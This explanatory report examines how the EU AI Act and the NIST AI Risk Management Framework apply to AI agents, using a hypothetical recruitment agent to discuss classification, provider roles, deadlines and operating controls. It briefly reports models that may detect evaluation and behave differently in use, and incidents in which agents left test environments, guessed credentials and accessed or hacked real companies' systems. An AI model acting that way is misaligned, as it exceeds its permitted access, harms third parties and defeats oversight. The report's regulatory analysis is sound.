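# Applying the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to AI Agents in Operation

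## What AI agents, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework are

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, is a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Both call on organisations to deal with the risks of an AI system before they release it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that read or change things outside it. One example is a program that reads job applications, books interviews and sends rejections. Neither text has separate rules for agents, so anyone who runs one has to work out how the general rules apply to it.

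### How an agent carries out a task

A hypothetical employer uses an agent for recruitment and receives 2,000 applications a month, about 500 a week. A recruiter instructs the agent to go through the new applications for the payroll clerk post, invite the suitable candidates to interview and write to the rest.

The agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a mailbox or a database itself, so ordinary software around it does that. This software passes the recruiter's instruction to the model, together with a list of the available tools. The model returns a request in a fixed format, such as a request to fetch application 417 from the applicant database. The software carries out the request and adds the result, a CV, to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces the next request, for the list of requirements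 for the post. Further requests follow: open an attached certificate, write a score to the database, find a free hour in the recruiter's calendar. The last request is to send an email, which affects the applicant directly by offering an interview or rejecting the application.

Each such request to outside software is a tool call. In this example, the agent makes 12 tool calls per application, or 24,000 a month. A trace is the linked record of all the steps the agent took on one task, which here is one application.

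*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits that set agents apart from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The paper treats tool calling as the critical difference from a language model on its own. That seems right for regulation, because faulty text does little until somebody acts on it, whereas a faulty tool call can directly reject a job candidate.

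This agent may take different steps if it is given the same application twice. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Most draws make no difference, but an early one can lead the agent to write the score instead of opening the certificate. The two runs then diverge, because everything the model produces later depends on what the earlier calls returned. The certificate counts in the candidate's favour in one run, while in the other neither the agent nor a person has opened it. The agent's surroundings also change between runs, for example as the recruiter's calendar fills up.

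This is largely why a test before release cannot settle how an agent will behave. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may behave subtly or even vastly differently under the same input conditions, and that most tests before release take place in controlled settings without the variety of real use. They add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. They conclude that testing has to continue after release, but they also found that good practice and validated methods for doing so are still at an early stage.

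### The AI Act as product-safety law

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It amended the Act two years later through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose stated aim is to simplify how the rules take effect. The original Act lists the functioning of the EU's internal market first among its purposes. It also protects rights, but its procedures come from the EU laws that govern the sale of products such as lifts, toys and machines. The maker shows that the product meets the legal requirements before selling it and must monitor it afterwards.

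How much of this machinery applies depends on the use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- High risk: the fullest set of duties applies to systems in listed uses or in regulated products. The Commission's own examples include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, so the agent above is a likely candidate.
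- Limited risk: the main duty is openness, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal or no risk: most AI systems sit here.

General-purpose AI models, the large models that others build on, have separate rules. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system around it are therefore regulated separately, and often two companies have different obligations.

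The Act divides most of the obligations for an AI system between its provider and its deployer. According to the definition reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. If the employer buys its recruitment agent from a software company, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds the agent itself and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

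Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After release, the provider must also systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Under *Article 3* of the Act, in its 2024 wording, this monitoring is meant to identify any need to "immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions", which is hard to reconcile with a yearly review of paperwork.

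An agent's behaviour may change after it passes a safety test, even if nobody has touched its code, because it depends on tools and data that other people change. According to Nannini and colleagues, earlier legal scholars had already observed that the Act presupposes discrete products, stable risks and fixed roles, while agents adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

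### Where agents fit in the Act

The Act does not define "agent". In a short answer on its help site for the law, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission says that the existing definitions and rules cover agents, which are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, because it usually has some interface, counts as an AI system. The Commission mentions the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, the transparency rules for agents that deal with people or generate content, and the high-risk requirements where an agent's use falls under them. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The answer is undated, but it gives the postponed application dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the Commission still held this view around the middle of 2026.

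Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. The definition of an AI system in *Article 3*, as reproduced in the European Commission's online edition, covers machines built to work with some degree of independence that derive from their input how to produce results, including decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets every element of this definition. Their reading fits the wording better, since a rejection email, for example, is an output that influences its environment. Lagodinsky's concern applies more strongly to the Act's duties than to its definition, because a duty that works well when a person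 reads a recommendation and then acts may fit badly when the system's output is itself the action.

The question became more practical in the autumn of 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) described a series of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. In one, a Google Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. The EU maintained that its rules already give regulators the tools they need, but legal experts questioned how far those powers extend. In October, the rules faced what Euronews, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), presented as their first enforcement test. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises advanced models, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and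 lawyers contested the Act's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. These cases concern developers testing their models, not employers running recruitment agents they have bought, but they show regulators applying the Act to agents without waiting for special rules.

The Commission had still not settled its general view in November. At a meeting on the 16th, the AI Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives, with possible topics for advice. Members could choose to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. The Commission describes the meeting in *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

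### The NIST framework

The AI RMF is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act. The US Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023 after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview. AI agents easily meet the definition of an AI system in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is close to the EU's: a machine-based system whose outputs influence real or virtual environments, with varying levels of autonomy.

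The central part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and responsibility across the organisation. Map means understanding one system in its setting, including its purpose, the people it affects and the parts that come from other companies. Measure means testing the system and tracking its risks, before deployment and regularly during operation. Manage means acting on those risks, from setting priorities to responding to incidents and switching the system off. The four functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

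NIST words these subcategories as outcomes that a well-run organisation would be able to show. Under MEASURE 2.4, the organisation monitors the behaviour of the system and its components in production. Under MANAGE 2.4, it has the means to override or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people understand who is responsible for doing so. The recruitment agent should therefore have an off switch, and someone should know they are responsible for it. NIST leaves organisations to decide how fast the switch has to work and how often someone has to check the agent's behaviour. It states that the actions in the framework are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them. This makes the framework easy to apply to new kinds of system, but it also means that two companies can both follow it with very different practices.

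A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's profile for generative AI, which includes the language models inside most agents, is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also known as NIST AI 600-1. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions to address them. One risk is confabulation, the confident production of false content. Another, more relevant to agents, is the integration of third-party components that nobody can inspect or trace. The suggested actions concentrate on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST included only risks for which evidence existed at the time and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems. This limit matters for agents because they have changed a good deal since July 2024.

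Neither document has a successor yet. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* home page describes version 1.0 as under revision and still lists the 2024 profile. Its newest addition is an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those subjects appears in the outcomes on monitoring and deactivation above. Anyone searching for the framework may also come across the term "superintelligence". A presidential order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", though it left existing legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026). NIST has renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the framework keeps its old name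 there.

### Audit afterwards and control during operation

A retrospective audit is one familiar way to show compliance with either kind of rule. Some months after the events, an auditor reads the policies and technical documents, samples past records and judges whether practice matched the rules. The auditor can use only the records that somebody kept, and the findings cannot undo what has already happened. An organisation can also build compliance into the agent's operation. Software then records each step as it occurs, and an automated policy check outside the model can allow, block or hold a proposed action before it takes effect. NIST's outcome GOVERN 1.5 allows both approaches because it includes ongoing monitoring and periodic review.

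Suppose the supplier of the CV-reading tool issues an update on 1 March, and from that day the tool returns only the first page of certain scanned files. Candidates whose payroll qualification is on page two now look unqualified, and the agent sends them rejections within minutes. Nothing crashes, and by the end of August the agent has handled 12,000 applications, of which 600, or one in twenty, had pages missing.

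In September an auditor draws 60 files at random. About three should be affected, and the chance that none are is a little under 5 per cent (0.95 to the power of 60), so the auditor will probably find a letter that contradicts the CV. Explaining the contradiction is harder, and depends on whether the trace records what the tool returned or only the final score. By then the jobs have gone to other people. If the fault had affected one application in a hundred, 120 in all, the same sample would have had about a 55 per cent chance of missing it (0.99 to the power of 60).

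A policy check could have caught the fault on 1 March. Before a rejection goes out, a few lines of code compare the number of pages in the file with the number the tool returned, and hold the email if they differ. The first affected rejection waits in a queue until a recruiter opens the file and sees page two. The software also records the hold, so the auditor in September finds the fault, its date and the name of the person who dealt with it. But someone would have had to anticipate missing pages. Without that rule, an agent with a complete trace and a dozen other checks would have sent the same letters and logged an exact copy of each.

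## Deciding which duties apply, to whom and from when

Whether the law requires anything like that page check depends on what the employer uses the agent for, which company counts as its provider, and the date. To settle these points, an organisation can first list every action the agent can take, the data involved, the systems the agent reaches and the people it affects. It can then classify the use, determine each company's legal role, and finally identify the supervising authority and when the duties start to apply.

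### Listing what the agent can do

The employer buys its recruitment agent from a software company, the agent vendor, which built it on a third company's language model. The agent uses the employer's applicant database, calendar and email account. It also uses another supplier's CV parser, which turns CV files into text. To schedule interviews, it gives instructions to a sub-agent, a separate agent from a scheduling vendor.

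The agent's 24,000 monthly tool calls come down to a handful of actions, so the inventory is short:

| Action | Data | System reached | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an application and the requirements of the post | Contact details, CV, certificates | Applicant database | Applicant |
| Extract the text of a file | CV, certificates | CV parser | Applicant |
| Record a score | Assessment of suitability | Applicant database | Applicant and rival applicants |
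| Book an interview | Applicant's name and availability, recruiter's appointments | Scheduling sub-agent, calendar | Applicant, recruiter |
| Send an invitation or rejection | Name, address, decision | Email account | Applicant |

The list should include every action the agent's permissions allow, even those nobody expects it to take. For example, if its database account can delete records, the list should include deletion. The list is also useful for the Map function of the NIST framework.

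Nannini and colleagues argue that this inventory determines a provider's duties, rather than the agent's architecture. Since most agents share one design, they attribute differences in legal treatment to the field an agent works in, the kind of external action it takes and whose rights that action affects. In their taxonomy of nine kinds of agent, one that ranks candidates and drafts rejections is subject to the AI Act's full high-risk duties and to the rule on automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A customer service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds must meet the AI Act's transparency rules and the GDPR, but it can become high-risk if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. A coding agent may have the most powerful tools of the three, including a terminal and access to cloud infrastructure, yet the only AI Act duty listed for it is transparency.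 If its code goes into digital products, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on product security, also applies.

The argument is stronger for EU law as a whole than for the AI Act alone. Under the AI Act, classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An inventory does not change that purpose, though it can reveal a bad description of the system. For example, a vendor will struggle to justify describing its product as an "inbox assistant" if the inventory shows that it writes suitability scores into an applicant database.

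### When a use is high-risk

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in two situations. The first is when the AI is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a toy, or is a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 narrowed this category by no longer counting AI used solely for convenience, automation or efficiency as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Few office agents fall into this category.

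The other situation matters far more for them. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

The system's purpose has to match a use on the list, so being used in one of these areas is not enough. For employment, the list includes recruitment and selection, in particular analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

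The European Commission published its interpretation in May 2026 as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It took comments until 23 July and has not yet issued a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the guidelines are still the best available indication of how regulators will read it.

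Under the Commission's draft, a recruitment system is high-risk if its evaluation "appreciably influences" the hiring decision, for example by scoring applicants or drawing up a shortlist, even if the system does not decide who gets the job. The Commission classifies a ranking tool as high-risk even though its users may override every recommendation, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. The employer therefore cannot take its agent out of the category by having a recruiter approve each email, since human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status.

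### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the Annex III list. The provider may claim the exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
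- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files, without evaluating the case.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how well someone will do a job is. The recruitment agent scores each applicant's suitability from a CV, so it profiles applicants and stays high-risk.

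The parts of a recruitment agent are harder to classify. According to the European Commission, a tool that schedules interviews can be exempt, as can one that organises CV data in a searchable database or sends acknowledgements of receipt. Under the draft guidelines, however, a vendor cannot avoid the rules by dividing a recruitment agent into such tools and claiming an exemption for each. The guidelines treat several AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and they give agentic systems as an example.

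The draft is less clear about the scheduling sub-agent. One passage allows an exemption for a procedural function linked to a high-risk system, if the function is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the assessment of an individual case. Another denies the exemption to any system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", apparently whatever its influence. The first rule seems better. Under it, a sub-agent that only finds a time for candidates already chosen stays exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it dropped a candidate who had no free hour that week, because it would then affect who gets interviewed. The second could deny an exemption to a simple calendar tool just because a customer had connected it to an agent.

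A provider that claims the exemption decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must write down its reasons before release and register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. National authorities can ask for the written assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules. An employer about to buy an agent can look it up in the database, as the Commission encourages deployers to do.

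### When a user gives a general agent a high-risk task

Many companies will have a general office agent that reads files and sends email, not a dedicated recruitment agent, and one day a recruiter will ask it to rank forty applicants. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet said it was an open question whether agents qualify as high-risk, but he expected that in many cases they would.

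Under the Commission's draft, if a provider presents an agent as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The agent is then high-risk from the start, and its provider has the corresponding duties. An exclusion must be clear and concrete and appear in all of the provider's material. Excluding high-risk uses only in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

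This reading puts pressure on sellers of general agents, because ranking job applicants is a highly foreseeable use. It also gives them a strong reason to exclude Annex III uses everywhere, which moves the legal risk to customers who ignore the exclusion.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on a provider's duties in any of three ways:

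- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may still allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The employer could do the first by offering the vendor's agent to applicants as its own branded careers assistant. The third covers a company that configures a general agent to rank applicants although its provider has excluded that use. It is less certain that a single instruction from one recruiter changes the intended purpose. The provider's description sets that purpose, so one could call the recruiter's request misuse of an unchanged product. A standing set-up with its own instructions, a connection to the applicant database and a weekly run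 looks much more like a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this question.

The company that takes over as provider has to carry out the conformity assessment, produce the technical documentation and monitor the system after release. The original provider must normally help, and since the 2026 amendment this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion therefore protects the seller of a general agent by keeping the product out of the high-risk category and by removing the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion, who must then document the seller's software alone.

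### Who has which role

In the recruitment example, none of this has happened. The employer uses the agent as its vendor intended and under the vendor's name, so the roles are as follows:

| Company | Supplies or does | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Uses the agent to fill posts | Deployer |
| Agent vendor | Sells the recruitment agent under its own name | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
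| Model company | Supplies the language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, and supplier to the agent vendor |
| Scheduling vendor | Supplies the sub-agent | Provider of an AI system that is probably exempt, and supplier to the agent vendor |
| Parser supplier | Supplies the CV parser | Supplier of a component, and also a provider if the parser is itself an AI system |

The agent vendor has the heaviest duties, although it controls neither the model nor the parser. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns that actual supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. For example, the recruitment agent sends every rejection through an email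 service that the employer probably chose years ago, and the agent vendor may have no contract with the company that runs it.

A company can also have different roles for different systems. The scheduling vendor is a provider when it sells its sub-agent and a deployer when it uses another company's agent to hire its own staff.

### Which duties remain for other agents

The European Commission points out that the Act's bans also apply to agents that are not high-risk, and that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design. For example, a shopping agent that exploits an elderly customer's confusion could violate these bans even if Annex III does not list its use.

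Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Until July 2026, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it, but the amended Article 4 no longer requires them to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

The main remaining duties are the transparency duties in Article 50. An agent that talks to people directly must tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, subject to some exceptions, and deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain published texts. These rules apply alongside the high-risk duties, so a recruitment agent that interviews applicants by chat must meet both sets. A voluntary code of practice offers a way to comply with the marking and labelling rules. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together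 the member states, have confirmed the code as adequate, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*.

For these agents, the AI Act does not require event logs, human oversight, post-market monitoring or reports of serious incidents. A coding agent can fall outside all of these duties and still cause great damage, for example by deleting a customer's production database. Its operator may want logs and policy checks anyway, and may need them under data protection law, cybersecurity law or a contract.

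### Which authority supervises the agent

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Which authority is responsible depends partly on who built the underlying model, so the architecture that Nannini and colleagues set aside matters here. Under Article 75, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over an AI system when the same provider, or two companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves.

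The rule for systems built on a company's own model has exceptions, in which national authorities stay in charge:

- AI systems related to products under the laws in Annex I
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

Recruitment is not among them. The agent vendor in the example uses another company's model, so a national authority supervises it. If the model company released its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise that product and receive the company's reports of any serious incidents. A national authority would still supervise the employer, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group.

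Wrongly rejecting one applicant could therefore involve two regulators, one for the agent's design and another for how the employer used it. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, so a three-week recruitment round could end before it replies. If it acts, it can inspect premises, demand access to the system and order the company to keep data and documents.

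### When the duties apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable is now:

- **2 February 2025:** the definitions, the duty on AI literacy and the original bans began to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** the rules for general-purpose AI models followed.
- **2 August 2026:** the general date of application, which brought in the transparency duties.
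- **2 December 2026:** new bans took effect on AI systems for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material. Generative systems already on the market before August also had to meet the marking rule by this date.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk rules start for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** they start for AI in regulated products.

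In December 2026, the bans, the literacy duty and the transparency rules apply to the recruitment agent, and the GDPR applies to its handling of applicants' data. The high-risk duties start to apply a year later.

The duties of post-market monitoring and incident reporting have no practical effect until Article 6 applies, because they concern high-risk systems and no system has that status before then. Formally, they have applied since August 2026, because the amended Article 113 postpones only three sections of Chapter III and these duties are in a different chapter. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reports too.

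Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. For a recruitment agent, the date is 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 because they appeared before the amendment. Only the first unit has to be sold before the rules start, so if the vendor lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model to other employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and the Act's bans apply to systems of any age.

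An agent vendor would be unwise to rely on this exemption. Software vendors often replace models, add tools and rewrite instructions, and any of these changes might be significant. The recitals of the 2024 Act treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Identifying a substantial modification means comparing the change with the initial conformity assessment, but an agent released under the grace period may never have had one. Its vendor would need its own record of the design as of 2 December 2027 to show that later changes were minor.

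### Where US law gives the NIST framework force

The AI RMF has no application date and no supervising authority. It gains legal effect in the United States when a statute, government policy or contract refers to it, and the effect depends on how the reference is worded.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, human oversight and ongoing monitoring. These practices overlap with outcomes in the framework, but an agency that follows the framework must still meet the memorandum's own list. The memorandum does not bind a private employer.

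Texas encourages companies to use NIST's work but does not require it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, provides a defence for a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for AI risk. An employer in Texas that wanted this defence for its recruitment agent would need evidence that it had put the profile into practice, such as records from the agent's operation.

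Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, went further by using the framework as a benchmark for the risk management programmes it required of deployers. In 2025, lawmakers postponed the law's effective date to 30 June 2026, and reform efforts continued after the postponement. A company with applicants in Colorado should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 provisions.

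## Turning articles and framework outcomes into operating controls

Once an employer has worked out its duties and their dates, it has to turn them into operating controls. An operating control is a check, record or procedure that works while the agent runs and has a named owner. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the recruitment agent while it is in use, and NIST's outcome MEASURE 2.4 calls for the organisation to monitor the agent's behaviour in production. Neither is specific enough to implement as written, so somebody first has to decide what counts as trouble, how anyone would notice it, and who then has to act.

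### From a clause to a control

A control needs seven entries. The page check that would have caught the CV parser's fault on 1 March looks like this when written out in full:

- Clause or outcome: Article 15(4), which requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and NIST's MANAGE 3.1, on monitoring what third parties supply.
- Event: the parser returns less than the whole file.
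- Signal: the number of pages returned is lower than the number in the file.
- Rule: any difference counts, and the check runs before a rejection goes out.
- Response: the software holds the email and puts the application in a recruiter's queue.
- Owner: an engineer at the agent vendor for the check, and a recruiter at the employer for the queue.
- Record: the file, both page counts, the time and the recruiter's decision.

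Most of the difficulty is in finding a signal that reliably indicates the event. An applicant is affected when the agent judges her on half a CV, but the software checks only the page count. If the parser returns both pages but garbles the second, the agent still judges her on half a CV, and the check passes. Whoever writes a control should therefore also record which events its signal will miss. In this example, counting the recognisable words on each page would catch some of the cases that the page count misses.

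The rule usually needs a number. The Act supplies very few, but it requires the provider to have some. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand (Article 9(8)), and must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use (Article 15(3)). If the agent vendor declares that the agent wrongly rejects at most 3 per cent of qualified applicants, the employer can compare that figure with its own experience.

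The rule also has to produce a workload that reviewers can handle. If it holds every tenth application and that comes to 50 a week, a recruiter needs five hours to review them at six minutes each. A recruiter who doesn't have those five hours will soon start clearing the queue without reading the applications.

Some clauses name no event that would prompt action. Article 9(2) describes risk management as a continuous process with regular systematic review, but it does not say when a review is due. The organisation therefore has to set the date itself. GOVERN 1.5 is useful here because it includes deciding how often reviews take place.

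The owner should be a person in a particular company, and choosing the company takes some thought. Staes-Polet describes risk identification as narrowing along the supply chain. The model company maps general routes to harm, others work out specific scenarios, and the deployer may only have to fill in a form. For agents, that probably gives the deployer too little to do. The deployer decides which mailboxes, databases and search tools its agent can reach, so some scenarios exist only because of those choices.

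### What software can test and what needs judgement

Software can fully verify compliance with some duties. It can compare the agent's outgoing tool calls with the log to find missing entries, and trigger the stop function in a test to check that no further calls follow. Other duties depend on terms such as "effectively", "appropriate" and "relevant", and a person has to decide whether those terms apply to the facts.

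A record of approval is easy to mistake for evidence of oversight. Suppose a recruiter approved all 500 of last week's emails. Software can confirm that each email has an approval from the recruiter's account, and that half the approvals took less than four seconds, but it cannot establish whether the recruiter understood the cases. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. A dashboard showing recorded approvals for 100 per cent of emails would be accurate but nearly worthless as evidence of that oversight.

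It is safer to split a duty such as human oversight into two controls. In the first, software counts what it can, including approvals made in four seconds. In the second, a named person compares a sample of approved emails with the CVs on a set date, decides whether the oversight works, and records her reasons so that an auditor who disagrees can challenge them.

### Pairing the articles with the outcomes

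The Act and the AI RMF overlap enough for one control to serve both. The pairings below are an unofficial interpretation. Most of the legal wording behind them is settled for now, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change Articles 9, 12 to 15 or 26, and changed only the paragraph of Article 50 on codes of practice.

| AI Act duty | Nearest AI RMF outcome | Signal and rule | Response and record | Owner | Test |
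|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(2): run a risk management process throughout the system's life | GOVERN 1.5: plan monitoring and periodic review, with clear roles | The review date arrives, or monitoring reveals a risk missing from the risk file | Review the file, then date and sign the result | Vendor's risk manager | Judgement |
| Article 12: build the system so that it can log events automatically | MEASURE 2.4: monitor the system's behaviour in production | The log has fewer entries than the agent made tool calls | Alert an engineer and record the gap | Vendor's engineering lead | Software |
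| Article 13(3): give deployers instructions covering limits, accuracy and oversight | MAP 3.5: define, assess and document human oversight | A new version is ready but the instructions describe the old one | Hold the release and file the new instructions | Vendor's product manager | Both |
| Article 14(4)(a) and (b): enable overseers to spot anomalies and avoid over-reliance | MAP 3.5, as above | A reviewer approves 50 held emails in a row within seconds each | Reread a sample and write down the findings | Employer's head of recruitment | Judgement |
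| Article 14(4)(e): enable overseers to stop the system safely | MANAGE 2.4: be able to override or deactivate the system | Any tool call follows a stop command | Revoke the agent's access and log the late call | Vendor's engineering lead | Software |
| Article 15(4): make the system resilient to errors and faults | MANAGE 3.1: monitor third-party resources and apply controls | The parser returns fewer pages than the file has | Hold the rejection and log both counts | Vendor's engineering lead | Software |
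| Article 26(1): use the system according to its instructions | GOVERN 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems | An agent's account is active but missing from the inventory | Suspend the account and record who opened it | Employer's IT manager | Software |
| Article 26(4): ensure relevant and representative input data | MANAGE 3.1, as above | The agent tries to read an unapproved source | Block the call and log the source | Employer's head of recruitment | Both |
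| Article 26(5): monitor operation and inform the provider | MEASURE 3.1: regularly identify and track existing and new risks | Recruiters overturn more than a set share of rejections in a week | Open a case and send it to the vendor | Employer's head of recruitment | Both |
| Article 26(7) and (11): inform workers and the people whom decisions concern | MEASURE 2.8: examine and document transparency risks | An application reaches scoring with no record of a notice | Send the notice before scoring and store its version | Employer's HR manager | Both |
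| Article 50(1): let people know they are dealing with AI | MEASURE 2.8, as above | A first email lacks the notice | Block the email and log the failure | Vendor's product manager | Both |
| Article 72: collect and analyse data on performance after release | MANAGE 4.1: carry out a monitoring plan after deployment | The month's data fail to arrive, or a figure leaves its planned range | Investigate and file the analysis | Vendor's risk manager | Both |
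| Article 73: report serious incidents to the authorities | MANAGE 4.3: communicate incidents and errors, and track the response | A complaint alleges discrimination | Assess it at once, record the reasons and report if required | Vendor's compliance officer | Judgement |

GOVERN 1.6, which calls for an inventory of AI systems, is the loosest match. The AI Act gives deployers no general duty to keep an inventory, but an employer needs to know which agents it has in order to follow their instructions.

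### Input data when the agent picks its own sources

Under Article 26(4), the deployer, here the employer, must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. This was fairly simple with older software, because the employer uploaded a file and answered for what was in it. An agent fetches its own material, which also counts as input data because the definition in Osborne Clarke's text of Article 3 includes data "directly acquired by" the system.

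Suppose that in April the employer switches on the vendor's optional web search tool. The recruiter wants the agent to look up payroll certificates in an online register of qualifications. The agent does so, but in some runs it also opens applicants' public profiles on a networking site, and it mentions an applicant's marathon times when explaining one score.

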